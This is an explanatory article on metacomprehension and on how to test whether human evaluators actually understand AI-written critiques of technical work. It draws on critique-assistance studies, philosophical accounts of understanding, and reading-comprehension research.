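# Metacomprehension and testing whether an evaluator has understood a critique

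## Accepting a critique and understanding it

Metacomprehension is a reader's judgment of how well they have understood a text. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly by having students read passages, predict their scores on a comprehension test and then take the test. More recently, it has been applied to the oversight of AI systems. People who judge an AI model's output, or other technical work, often do so with the help of a critique, which is a written account of what is wrong with the work and why. In many cases, another AI model wrote the critique. An evaluator, the person who reads the critique and then judges the work, may agree with it because they understand the flaw or because it sounds right. Readers are poor judges of which is true of them, so an evaluator's understanding has to be tested because asking them whether they understood is not a reliable measure.

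### How critiques help

Developers train many AI models on human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not have time to find a mistake in a long program or a summary of an unfamiliar document. With a critique, the evaluator can check whether a stated fault is there instead of searching the whole work. This approach depends on faults usually being easier to confirm than to find.

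In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Some labelers (people paid to write and rate text) wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and recorded what it was. Other labelers then looked for faults, and they found the intended flaw 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's reviews to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, and the researchers warned that these could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

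AI critics have since been tested on scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and the rest from AI agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro, with access to the manuscript and any supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer rated best on each paper. But 92.3% of the best human reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with between 81.9% and 86.2% of the models'. Stronger models have come out since, so these error rates probably overstate the present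 ones. Even so, an evaluator who reads such a critique will often find problems they would have missed, and sometimes criticisms that are wrong.

### One critique, two evaluators

In an invented example, a team uses 1,000 scans from 200 patients to build a classifier, a program that sorts medical scans into diseased and healthy. The team assigns each scan at random to either a training set, from which the classifier learns, or a test set, used to measure its accuracy, and reports 92% accuracy. According to an AI-written critique, the same patients appear in both sets, so the score partly measures how well the classifier recognizes patients.

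Suppose each patient contributed five scans and four scans in five went into training. A test scan comes from a patient absent from the training set only if that patient's other four scans all landed in the test set too. The chance of that is about 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.0016, so on average fewer than one of the 200 test scans meets this condition. Scans of one person resemble each other in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the shape of the ribs or an old fracture, and they tend to carry the same diagnosis. A classifier can therefore score well by matching a test scan to training scans of the same person and repeating their diagnosis. This does not work on new patients, and the 92% figure does not show how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on it.

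Two evaluators read the critique. Rosa follows the reasoning just given. Karl does not, but he marks the study as flawed because he has used this critic many times and found it reliable. Both accept the critique, meaning that they take it to be right, whatever their reason. Both reach the correct verdict by rejecting the 92% claim, and if the form asks for a reason, both write "same patients in training and test". The form therefore doesn't show that only Rosa followed the reasoning.

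Rosa and Karl respond differently once the case changes. Suppose the team replies that it has deleted every duplicate image, so that no scan is on both sides of the split. Rosa sees that this doesn't fix the problem, because the same patients are still on both sides. Karl has no critique of the reply and can only guess. The next study detects a disease from speech, using 30 recordings from each of 40 speakers, split at random by recording, and it comes with no critique. Rosa spots the same flaw, but Karl lets the study through. Another study uses one scan from each of 1,000 patients, and the critic mistakenly raises the same complaint as before. Rosa rejects it because there are no shared patients for the classifier to recognise, while Karl accepts it.

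Experiments on critique assistance have seldom tested whether evaluators understood the critiques they accepted. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, labelers could press a button to adopt a model's critique as their own, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Because the researchers worried that people might be accepting bad critiques, they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the critiques of them. The writers considered 71% valid when labelers had assistance and 73% when they had none. That is decent evidence that assistance did not introduce many errors. It doesn't show whether labelers understood the critiques, because one who had thought a critique through and one who adopted it because it sounded plausible would have left the same record.

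### What understanding a flaw consists of

Of the philosophical accounts of what it takes to understand why something is so, Alison Hills's is the best suited to testing. She sets it out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and *Understanding Why* (2016). Let *p* be the fact in question and *q* the reason for it. In the scan example, *p* is that the 92% score overstates how well the classifier will do on new patients, and *q* is that scans of the same patients lie on both sides of the split. According to Hills, a person who understands why *p* can, in suitable circumstances, do the six things in the table below, where *p′* and *q′* stand for a similar but different fact and its reason.

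The last column, added to Hills's list, names a check that could reveal each ability. In teach-back, the tester asks the evaluator to explain the flaw in their own words, corrects the explanation and asks again. A self-explanation prompt is a request to explain to oneself, while reading or deciding, why something holds. Transfer questions are about a case the critique did not cover, and in prediction tasks the evaluator forecasts an outcome that the tester can then observe.

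| Ability on Hills's list | In the scan example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Follow the critique from shared patients to an inflated score | Self-explanation prompt |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | Tell a colleague how a classifier gains from earlier scans of the same person | Teach-back |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Told only how the team split the scans, expect lower accuracy on new patients | Prediction task |
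| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Told how the speech study split its recordings, conclude that its score is too high | Transfer question |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Told that the classifier did worse in the clinic, suggest shared patients as the reason | Teach-back, with the critique out of sight |
| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | Told that the speech detector fails on new speakers, look for shared speakers | Transfer question |

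A person with the critique in front of them can largely fake the first two abilities by rearranging its sentences. The two that involve a new case are much harder to fake, because the critique does not contain the answer.

From here on, understanding a flaw means being able to say why it is a flaw, recognise it elsewhere, tell when it is absent and predict its effects. Most of this comes from Hills. Telling when the flaw is absent is only implicit in Hills's list, in that someone who draws the right conclusion from a similar reason should also refrain from drawing it when the reason is missing. It needs separate mention because an evaluator who has learned to report "leakage" for every random split would score perfectly on a test made up only of flawed studies. Predicting effects applies Hills's step from *q* to *p* to measurable outcomes, such as the score after the team splits the data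 again by patient.

Robert Nozick's distinction between explanation and understanding fits this part of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that, for Nozick, explanation shows a thing's actual connections with other things, whereas understanding places it in a network of possibilities and shows what it would be connected to if circumstances were different. Rosa's advantage over Karl is almost entirely of this second kind, because she has views about splits that nobody made.

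Even specialists can find it hard to tell when a flaw is absent. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and had a language model insert one methodological flaw into a copy of each. People with graduate training in the field reviewed 210 of the pairs and, after reading a description of the intended flaw, judged 44 invalid or ambiguous. In most of those cases they agreed that the method had changed but regarded the new version as a legitimate alternative, a trade-off, or a concern whose severity depended on unstated assumptions. The sample leaned towards difficult items, and the researchers estimate that 86% of the full set is sound. Still, a test of understanding needs an answer that competent people agree on, and while there is one for shared patients, there may not be one for subtler complaints about a study.

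In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills's account is too narrow and cannot explain the importance of first-personal experience in coming to understand a moral matter. Experience may matter in research too. A scientist whose own classifier once failed on new patients probably sees the flaw faster and takes it more seriously than one who has only read about it. Even if Hills's list does not fully define understanding, a tester can still use it as evidence, because testers cannot observe understanding directly and have to go by what people can do. Some people grasp a flaw but cannot put it into words. They would fail a teach-back but might do very well on a prediction task, which is one reason not to rely on a single check.

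Psychology offers a second way to describe the gap between Rosa and Karl. The psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed that a reader builds three mental representations of a text at once. The first is of the wording, and a reader who has only this can repeat that "the same patients appear in the training and the test data". The second holds the text's propositions and the links between them, which lets the reader paraphrase the sentence as "one person's scans can be on both sides of the split". The deepest is the situation model, which combines what the text describes with what the reader already knew. Here, the reader would picture the classifier treating a patient's fifth scan as it treated the other four.

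To understand the critique, a reader has to supply a fact it leaves out, which is that one patient's scans tend to carry the same diagnosis. If they didn't, recognising the patient would not help the classifier. Someone who has only the wording and the stated propositions can answer any question whose answer is in the critique, but will not be able to say whether the complaint still holds for patients whose diagnosis changed from scan to scan. Memory for wording and stated propositions also fades fairly quickly, while the situation model lasts longer, so a question asked the next day is harder to answer from the text alone.

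### Belief, recall, trust and the feeling of insight

Karl believes that the study is flawed, but that is not enough to show that he understands the critique. The harder case is someone who also believes the correct reason. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a father whose house has burned down because of faulty wiring. His young son asks why, and the father tells him. The boy has the right answer but no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down. Kenneth Boyd discusses the case in *Testifying Understanding*. An evaluator who writes "invalid, because patients overlap" but cannot say how overlap raises a score is in the same position as the boy, and a form with a box for reasons will not reveal this.

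AI models that act as evaluators can also identify a flaw without giving it proper weight. Ebadian and colleagues showed models the original and the altered design side by side and asked which was sounder. Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models in the test, picked the original in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. When models chose the flawed design, their written reasoning often named the flaw correctly but excused it, for instance as standard practice in the field. One model favoured a design in which information about the right answers leaked into the training material because the proposal had openly disclosed the leak, but its reasoning did not account for the leak's effect on the result. Telling the models that one design contained a flaw and asking them to find it raised accuracy on a hard subset, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in weighing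 the flaw properly.

Recall is easier to mistake for understanding when people put what they remember in their own words. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find faults in data analyses that an AI model had carried out and described in plain language. The participants first restated the AI's method in their own words. They saw a highlighted note saying that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus. They caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. One participant complained that more of the data should go to testing than to training, which misunderstands the purpose of the split.

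In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu laid out the AI's method in separate steps. The restatements became more complete and often followed the AI's outline. But this change alone substantially improved detection of only one flaw, a fairly obvious one in which the AI had tested a single price when the task gave a range. The survey was small and its participants read explanations, not critiques, so it is only indirect evidence here. It does suggest that people can restate a text better without understanding it better. A reader can also understand a flaw without remembering the critique. Someone may forget every sentence of the scan critique within a month, and so fail a memory test on it, but still notice shared speakers in the speech study.

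Justified trust is harder to separate from understanding than belief or recall is. Linda Zagzebski and Hills both hold that testimony, or being told something by someone who knows, can pass on knowledge but not understanding. They think a good teacher can at most arrange the conditions in which a student comes to understand. Boyd disagrees in *Testifying Understanding*, arguing that telling is enough when a matter is easy to understand, either for anybody or for a person with the right background. Suppose an experienced statistician who trusts the critic completely reads that the team split the scans at random although patients had several each. The statistician trusts and understands at the same moment, from the same sentence. If Boyd is right, heavy reliance on a critic is no sign that understanding is missing. It also follows that no critique conveys understanding to everyone. The same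 paragraph may convey it to the statistician but not to Karl, so a check has to test the reader, however clear the text is.

An evaluator can feel that they understand a critique when they don't. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel observed that an explanation may relieve a person's puzzlement and still be no good as science, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that conspiracy theorists draw a rich sense of understanding from very poor explanations. Henk de Regt went further and argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. The scan example illustrates both points. A third evaluator reads the critique and suddenly concludes that the classifier memorised the test scans. This is wrong, since no test scan was in the training set, but the idea is vivid, supports the right verdict and feels like understanding. The mistake matters when the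 team announces that it has deleted all duplicate images, because this evaluator will think this fixes the flaw. The statistician does understand the flaw but has seen it dozens of times and feels nothing in particular.

### Whether trust is enough

An obvious objection is that the evaluator's job is to reach the right verdict. If the critic is right more often than the evaluator would be alone, deferring to it is sensible, just as patients defer to good doctors without learning physiology. Testing for understanding would take time and penalise Karl for behaving rationally.

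The usual reply is that trust makes the verdict no better than the critic, and a little algebra shows how much this is worth. Let *c* be the share of critiques that are correct. Karl accepts them all, so he is right about a share *c* of them. Rosa thinks for herself. She rejects a share *r* of the wrong critiques and, since she also makes mistakes, a share *s* of the correct ones. She is then right about a share

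*c*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *c*)*r*

of them. This exceeds *c* only when *r*/*s* is greater than *c*/(1 − *c*). Take *c* to be 0.862, the correctness that Kim and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. Rosa must then reject wrong critiques more than about six times as readily as correct ones. If she rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, she is right 88.8% of the time and beats Karl. If she rejects half of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones, she falls to 84.5% and would have done better to copy him. The bar rises as critics improve. At 95% correctness the required ratio is 19, and at 99% it is 99.

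So the objection is a serious one, and it gets stronger each year. An evaluator whose understanding is shaky can do harm by overruling a good critic, and if the only aim is to get as many individual verdicts right as possible, Karl's policy will work better in some fields.

Because Karl would agree with the critic in any case, his accuracy can never rise above *c*, and he repeats all the critic's mistakes, including its failures to mention flaws. Anyone who already has the critique learns nothing more from his verdict, so it is no use as a check on the critic or as feedback for training it. If the critic moves into a field it handles badly, Karl's verdicts will also get worse, and nothing in them will show it.

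Karl's trust is justified by the critic's good record, which exists because people earlier checked its critiques on their merits. If every evaluator worked as he does, nobody would add to that record, and his reasons for trust would slowly go out of date. A second AI critic is a limited substitute for these human checks. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper and found that two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of pairs, against about 3% for two human reviewers. They did not measure how often the models share their mistakes, but with that much overlap, agreement between two AI critics is probably weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

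None of this makes trust a fault. The ethics blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) argues that a person who already understands a claim loses nothing when an expert confirms it, and may be spared a mistaken change of mind. Rosa can rely on the critic as much as Karl does and still notice when the complaint about shared patients is made about a study that has none. Only experiments can settle whether people who pass a test of understanding are better at noticing such errors, since an evaluator may understand a critique and still miss that it is false of the work being evaluated.

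## How accurately people judge their own comprehension

The easiest way to find out whether an evaluator has understood a critique is to ask, but the answer is useful only if people can judge their own comprehension accurately. The evidence on this comes from readers of textbook passages and explanatory articles, so it applies to critiques by analogy. The analogy seems fairly close, since an evaluator who claims to have understood a critique is making much the same judgment as a student who predicts a test score.

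### The standard experiment

Maki and Berry (1984) and Glenberg and Epstein (1985) ran the first experiments with what became the standard design. Participants read several texts, often six, and rate or predict their comprehension of each before taking a test on it. The researcher correlates each participant's ratings with their test scores, then averages the correlations across participants. Psychologists call this relative accuracy, because it measures how well a reader's ratings rank the texts relative to one another.

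The correlation between ratings and test scores has to be calculated within each person. Suppose that strong readers rate every text highly, weak readers rate every text low, and none can tell which texts they understood best. Across the group, high ratings would still go with high scores. But an evaluator with five critiques and time to reread one needs to know which they understood worst, and a correlation across people doesn't measure that ability.

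The first two experiments, both reviewed in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information* (Chadwick, 2023), found that people judged their own comprehension poorly. Maki and Berry's college students read textbook chapters and judged how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Their ratings correlated with performance at .15 among students who scored above the median and at −.03 among the rest. Glenberg and Epstein used one-paragraph texts and asked participants whether inferences from them were true or false. The average correlations ran from .04 to .12, and about 44% of participants had a negative correlation, meaning they tended to do worse where they felt surer. Participants were typically right less than 85% of the time when they chose the highest confidence rating, and still right more than half the time when they chose the lowest, though guessing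 alone would get half right.

### Ranking and overall level

Most researchers measure relative accuracy with a statistic called gamma, which compares the texts two at a time. A pair of texts is concordant if the one with the higher rating also has the higher test score, and discordant if it has the lower score. With *C* concordant pairs and *D* discordant pairs,

gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

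Gamma is 1 for a reader who ranks every pair correctly and −1 for one who gets every pair backwards. Guessing gives 0 on average. Pairs with equal ratings or equal scores do not count.

In this invented example, a reader has rated five texts from 1 to 5 and then taken a test on each:

| Text | Rating | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 80% |
| C | 3 | 40% |
| D | 2 | 70% |
| E | 1 | 50% |

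Five texts make ten pairs. The reader rated A above C and E, B above C, D and E, and D above E, and the scores were in the same order for all six pairs. In the other four pairs (A and B, A and D, C and D, C and E), the text with the lower rating had the higher score. Gamma is therefore (6 − 4)/(6 + 4), or 0.20.

The share of untied pairs that the reader orders correctly is *C*/(*C* + *D*), which equals (1 + gamma)/2. For this reader it is 60%, compared with 50% on average for random guessing.

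Bias measures whether the ratings are too high or too low overall, which gamma does not. It is the average of predicted score minus actual score. Suppose each rating point in the example stands for a predicted 20%, so that the reader expected 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. These predictions average 60%, and so do the actual scores, so the bias is zero. A reader can therefore be exactly right about their overall level and still have little idea which texts they understood. If the same reader lowers every rating by one point, the average prediction drops to 40% and the bias to −20 percentage points, but gamma is still 0.20 because the order of the texts hasn't changed.

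Bias also depends on the test. If the examiner switches to harder questions and every score falls by 20 points, the reader will look more overconfident, even though their predictions haven't changed. This is one reason researchers have mostly preferred relative accuracy. But both measures matter for an evaluator, because high bias leads them to judge critiques they should have reread first, and low relative accuracy leads them to reread the wrong ones.

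### Average accuracy

Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020, *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*) combined the results of 94 studies and found an average relative accuracy of .24 (95% confidence interval .21 to .26). If .24 is read as a gamma, people correctly judge which of two texts they understood better about 62% of the time. The true figure may be slightly lower, because some researchers use Pearson's correlation instead of gamma, and a Pearson correlation of .24 corresponds to only about 58% for scores that follow a bell curve.

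Other reviews report similar figures. Two older ones that Chadwick cites both found .27, one from 25 studies and the other from 36 experimental conditions. *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* by Yang and colleagues (2023) is the largest, with 115 studies and 15,889 participants. According to Beijing Normal University, where Yang works, the average was .178 for readers who had no special help. Interpreted as a gamma, that corresponds to ordering about 59% of pairs correctly, which is only slightly better than chance.

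The reviews combined different mixes of tests and readers, which alone could explain the gap between .18 and .27. Longer tests produce higher correlations. When Weaver (1990) reused Glenberg and Epstein's materials, the average correlation was .08 with one question per text, .19 with two and .32 with four. Readers seem to expect questions about details unless told otherwise, and their ratings predict their scores on such questions better than their scores on questions that require inferences.

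Prinz told Hoffmann (2021), in *Self-regulated learning*, that the studies covered readers from primary-school age to 70, and that university students judged their own comprehension more accurately than schoolchildren did. People who read on a screen were also somewhat more accurate than people who read on paper. Prinz suggested that this was because readers had grown used to screens.

Text difficulty has a less certain effect on accuracy. Weaver and Bryant found an average gamma of .69 for texts of intermediate difficulty and about .30 for easy and hard ones, which would be a large effect if it were dependable. Lin and colleagues also found the best accuracy at medium difficulty, but it was lower, at .47. Prinz and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared studies by the reading level of their texts.

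Rewording the question does not seem to make people's judgments much more accurate. Lin and colleagues asked readers about their understanding, their confidence and the ease of the text, and the average gammas were .15, .14 and .14. Prinz and colleagues found no significant difference between judgments of understanding and predictions of test performance. So replacing "Did you understand the critique?" with "How well would you do on a test about it?" would probably help little.

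People may judge their understanding more accurately when the question is narrower. Chadwick studied this because British health services ask panels of volunteers to read draft patient leaflets and judge how understandable they are, which assumes that the volunteers can tell. In three experiments with health texts and participants who were not all students, judgments of understanding were only weakly related to test answers. Judgments about a specific idea in the text predicted understanding better than judgments about the whole text, but earlier comparisons had given mixed results, so the advantage is uncertain. If it holds for critiques, an evaluator of the medical-scan study would give a more informative answer to "Do you see why having the same patients in both sets raises the score?" than to a question about the whole critique.

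### Texts on related subjects

Most of these experiments used texts on unrelated subjects, such as volcanoes and monetary policy. The texts an evaluator reads are usually more alike, because critiques of the same work concern the same data and methods and use many of the same words.

Psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago tested whether such overlap makes self-judgment harder. They randomly assigned students to read one of two sets of six textbook excerpts, each about 800 words long. One set came entirely from social psychology and closely related research methods, with topics such as conformity, cognitive dissonance and the placebo effect. The other set had three of the same excerpts and three from distant parts of psychology, with topics such as language disorders caused by brain damage. After reading all six, students predicted how many of five questions on each text they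 would get right, then answered the questions. The texts did not state any of the answers, so students had to infer them.

The two groups, 160 students in all, did equally well on the test and made equally high predictions. Relative accuracy was near its usual level for the varied set but significantly lower for the overlapping set, where it did not differ reliably from zero. Bias was about the same in both groups, with roughly two-thirds of students overconfident. Overlap made it harder for students to tell which texts they had understood better, but did not change their overall confidence.

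One possible explanation was that students had mixed up the titles when they made their predictions. To test this, a second experiment with 203 students had those who read the overlapping set (six biology excerpts this time) also make a prediction straight after each text. Their average gamma was only .10, equivalent to ordering 55% of pairs correctly, and again significantly lower than for a varied set. The biology texts were harder than the varied ones, which complicates the comparison, but the difference in gamma remained when the researchers adjusted for test scores and predictions. They suspect that the usual averages of around .27 overestimate accuracy for people who read about a single subject, because most studies have used varied texts.

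Suppose an evaluator of the scan study receives three critiques. The first is the familiar complaint that the training and test sets share patients. The second is that the team adjusted the brightness of every image using an average taken over both sets, and the third is that the team stopped training when the test score was highest. In all three, information from the test set influenced the classifier's training, so an evaluator who understands one critique may easily feel they understand them all. The Illinois experiments give some reason to expect this, and to doubt an evaluator who reports understanding the first two critiques but not the third.

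These results do not show that the same effect occurs with critiques. Critiques are usually much shorter than 800 words. The students had to work from memory, but an evaluator can normally keep the critiques open while judging them and check each complaint against the work itself. Critiques of one paper also vary in how much they overlap. A complaint about a data split and one about a missing citation may be as easy to tell apart as texts on volcanoes and monetary policy. And because overlap left bias unchanged, these results give no reason to think that reading several critiques of the same work makes people more overconfident overall.

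### Whether experts judge themselves better

In Maki and Berry's study, the correlation between comprehension ratings and test scores was higher for students who scored better. This fits the idea that able people, or people who know a field well, are better at knowing what they have understood. But the test was multiple choice, and guessing alone can produce this pattern. A student who rightly gives a text a low rating and then guesses the answers correctly looks like a poor judge of their own understanding. Weak students guess more often, so guessing lowers their measured accuracy more.

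In *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* (2025), Hu, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using only tests that required people to recall the answer. They reanalysed data from 2,406 people in 13 studies. Participants had studied items one at a time, estimated how likely they were to remember each, and then tried to recall them. Those who recalled more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would recall. The correlation between the two abilities was −.10, which is small, but 31 of the 43 separate results were negative.

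To make sure this result didn't come from measuring both abilities with the same answers, Hu and colleagues gave 102 people two separate tasks. One tested their memory of 30 paintings, and in the other they predicted their recall of Swahili words. People who remembered more about the paintings had lower gammas on the Swahili words, with a correlation of −.23. In another experiment, which used only word pairs and had 481 participants, the correlation was −.27.

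The reason seems to be that good learners remember many things they expect to forget. In an invented example, two people each study 20 words and predict that they will remember ten of them. The weaker learner recalls five of those ten and two of the others. This gives 5 × 8 = 40 concordant pairs and 5 × 2 = 10 discordant pairs, for a gamma of 0.60. The stronger learner recalls nine of the expected ten and eight of the others, which gives 18 concordant pairs and 8 discordant pairs, for a gamma of 0.38. The stronger learner's gamma is lower because they recalled eight words they had expected to forget.

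Bias can look quite different in the same people. Both learners in the example expected to recall ten words, but the weaker one recalled seven and the stronger one 17. Hu and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Swahili task, where the worst-performing quarter of participants overestimated their recall by 42 percentage points on average and the best-performing quarter underestimated theirs by 8. So weak performers can be badly overconfident about their overall level and still rank items a little better than strong performers do.

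The reanalysed studies tested memory. People learned word pairs, lists of words and images, and an "expert learner" was someone who remembered a lot of them. A statistician who reads a critique of a statistical method is an expert in a different sense, and has to understand an argument. Hu and colleagues' results are therefore not evidence that specialists are worse than other people at judging their understanding of critiques.

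Research on texts gives little reason to think that specialists judge their own comprehension more accurately than novices do. Chadwick cites three studies in which people who knew more about a subject were no better at telling which texts on it they had understood. In all three, however, researchers measured expertise by asking participants how much they knew, which is itself a self-judgment. Chadwick's own experiments tested reading ability and background knowledge, and neither reliably affected how well participants' judgments predicted their answers. A specialist will understand more critiques than a novice, which is a good reason to employ one. But if the specialist reports being less sure of the third critique than of the first two, that report probably deserves no more weight than a novice's would.

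### Objections to gamma

All these figures depend on the measure, and gamma has known faults. The most obvious is that it is calculated from so few texts per participant. With five texts and no ties, the scores can fall in 120 different orders relative to the ratings, and in 49 of them at least six of the ten pairs are concordant. Someone who rated the texts at random would therefore match or exceed the gamma of 0.20 in the earlier example about 41% of the time. A reader would need a gamma of at least 0.80 to reach a level that random ratings produce less than 5% of the time.

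An average over hundreds of people can still be precise because chance errors even out, but a figure for one person is nearly useless. Much of the variation between individuals, including some of the negative correlations that Glenberg and Epstein found, may be noise. An organisation would have to test each of its evaluators on far more than five critiques to learn which of them could be trusted to judge their own understanding.

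Ties cause a different problem, because gamma leaves them out. If the reader in the example had rated the first four texts 5 and the last one 1, six of the ten pairs would be tied and drop out. Of the remaining four, three would be concordant and one discordant, so gamma would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 even though the reader had distinguished between fewer texts. Chadwick cites work by Masson and Rotello showing that leaving out ties makes gamma systematically too high, and work by Higham and Higham showing that the problem grows when people have fewer ratings to choose from.

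Gamma can't be calculated for people who give every text the same rating, so researchers have to leave them out. The Illinois group excluded 18 of its 178 participants for this reason in the first experiment and 13 of 216 in the second. Such people may be common among evaluators. Someone who ticks "understood" for every critique has not ranked the critiques, so their relative accuracy can't be measured.

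Unreliable tests lower the measured accuracy of people's judgments. If a test has only a few questions, luck accounts for a large part of each score, and even a reader with perfect self-knowledge cannot predict luck. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in understanding. The observed Pearson correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of that reliability, so with a reliability of .36, a true correlation of .40 would show up as .24. Dunlosky and Lipko (2007), in *Metacomprehension*, argued that the usual method may itself limit accuracy, and presented evidence that people can reach high accuracy under a different one.

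The true average could therefore be somewhat above or below the published one, since ties inflate it and short tests deflate it. Instead of gamma, Chadwick used a statistical model that predicts each answer from the reader's judgment and allows for differences between people, texts and questions. The model doesn't require a separate correlation for each reader, so tied ratings still count. On average the relationship was still positive but weak, and Chadwick concluded that such judgments give little indication of whether readers have understood the critical parts of a document.

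## Why self-judgments fail and what improves them

Readers judge their comprehension poorly because they cannot inspect it. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people instead use cues, such as how familiar the subject is or how quickly an answer comes to mind, to infer how well they have learned something. De Bruin, Dunlosky and Cavalcanti explain in *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education* (2017) that doctors in training do the same. An intern deciding how far to trust an unconfirmed diagnosis may feel surer because it occurred to them at once or because they have seen the disease before. Whether these are good reasons depends on how often quick or familiar diagnoses turn out to be right.

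An accurate judgment therefore needs a cue that goes with real understanding and a reader who relies on it. The two combine simply if the reader uses one cue, all the relationships are linear, and ratings are related to test scores only through that cue. Then

correlation of ratings with scores = (correlation of ratings with the cue) × (correlation of the cue with scores).

Suppose a reader's ratings correlate .8 with ease of reading, but ease of reading correlates only .3 with test scores. The reader's accuracy is then the product of the two, .24, which is also the average that Prinz and colleagues found. Accuracy would rise only to .30 if the ratings followed ease of reading perfectly, but to .56 if they correlated .8 with a cue that predicts test scores at .7.

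### Which cues predict understanding

Some cues are available before a person starts reading, including interest in the subject, familiarity with it and confidence in one's own ability. An evaluator who has worked with medical scans for years may feel sure of understanding any critique of a scan study. That confidence may be justified on average, but it is about the same for every critique of the study, so it cannot show which ones the evaluator did not understand.

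Reading supplies further cues, many of them from memory of the text, such as how smoothly it read or how many details the reader can recall afterwards. These cues are good guides to how well the reader will answer questions about details. Karl, who accepted the scan critique without following it, can clearly remember that the same patients were in both sets, and if he takes this as a sign that he understood the critique, he will rate himself highly.

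The most useful cues come from the situation model, the reader's mental picture of what the text describes. A reader may notice that the steps of an argument fit together, or that they can't see where a conclusion came from. These cues matter for some questions and not others. *The Effects of Comprehension-Test Expectancies on Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, 2019) used a text on volcanoes with both kinds of question. One asked how many of the world's volcanoes lie around the Pacific, which a reader could answer by remembering a single sentence. Another asked where a volcano is least likely. The text placed most volcanoes at the edges of continents, along island chains or under the sea, so the reader had to infer that the middle of a continent was the best answer.

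The two types of question seem to measure different things. Scores on open-ended questions about how and why things happen correlated with scores on the inference questions (.52) but not with scores on the memory questions (.06). When readers could keep the text in front of them, they did much better on the memory questions but not on the inference questions. Evaluators usually have the critique open, so memory questions would be a poor test of whether they understood it.

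Most readers judge their comprehension by the wrong cues. When Thiede and colleagues asked college students in 2010 how they had judged theirs, most named their memory of the text or something more superficial. The minority who said they had relied on their ability to link ideas judged themselves more accurately. Jaeger and Wiley found the same in 2014. In their study, readers who used situation-model cues predicted their inference scores more accurately, but not their memory scores.

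### Keywords written after a delay

One remedy is to give readers a task that produces better cues. In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), 66 students read six encyclopedia articles of more than 1,000 words each. One group read all six and then wrote five keywords capturing the essence of each article. For an article on the Titanic, these might include "iceberg" and "shipwreck". A second group wrote the keywords straight after each article, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated their understanding of each article and took a test on it.

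The students who wrote keywords after the delay were much better at telling which articles they had understood. De Bruin and colleagues report that ratings in keyword experiments of this kind correlated with test scores at .71, compared with .25 when students wrote no keywords. If these correlations are gammas, students ordered about 86% of pairs of texts correctly instead of about 63%. Writing keywords immediately did not improve students' judgments.

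Thiede and colleagues then let the students reread any articles they chose and tested them again. Each group chose between two and three articles on average, but the delayed-keyword group chose far better.

| Group | Chosen articles: first test | Chosen articles: second test | Other articles: first test | Other articles: second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords after a delay | 27% | 71% | 78% | 67% |
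| Keywords immediately | 43% | 51% | 49% | 46% |
| No keywords | 44% | 57% | 55% | 60% |

All three groups had done about equally well on the first test. On the second, the delayed-keyword group answered 66% of the new questions correctly, against 51% and 55% in the other groups. Some of the change in scores within that group is probably due to chance, since very low scores tend to rise on a second test and very high ones to fall, but chance does not explain the group's overall lead. Better self-knowledge may not fully explain it either, because the delayed-keyword students also acted more consistently on their ratings. The correlation between rating an article highly and choosing to reread it was −.79 in their group, compared with about −.35 in the others. The experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from having better ratings and how much from following them.

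The delay matters because memory for wording fades faster than the situation model. Just after reading, a student can easily think of five keywords even for an article they barely followed, so every article feels much the same. A few articles later, the wording has mostly faded. Keywords still come easily for an article the student understood, but slowly or not at all for one they didn't, and the student can use this difference as a cue to judge their understanding. The cue predicts test performance well because the test also comes after the wording has faded.

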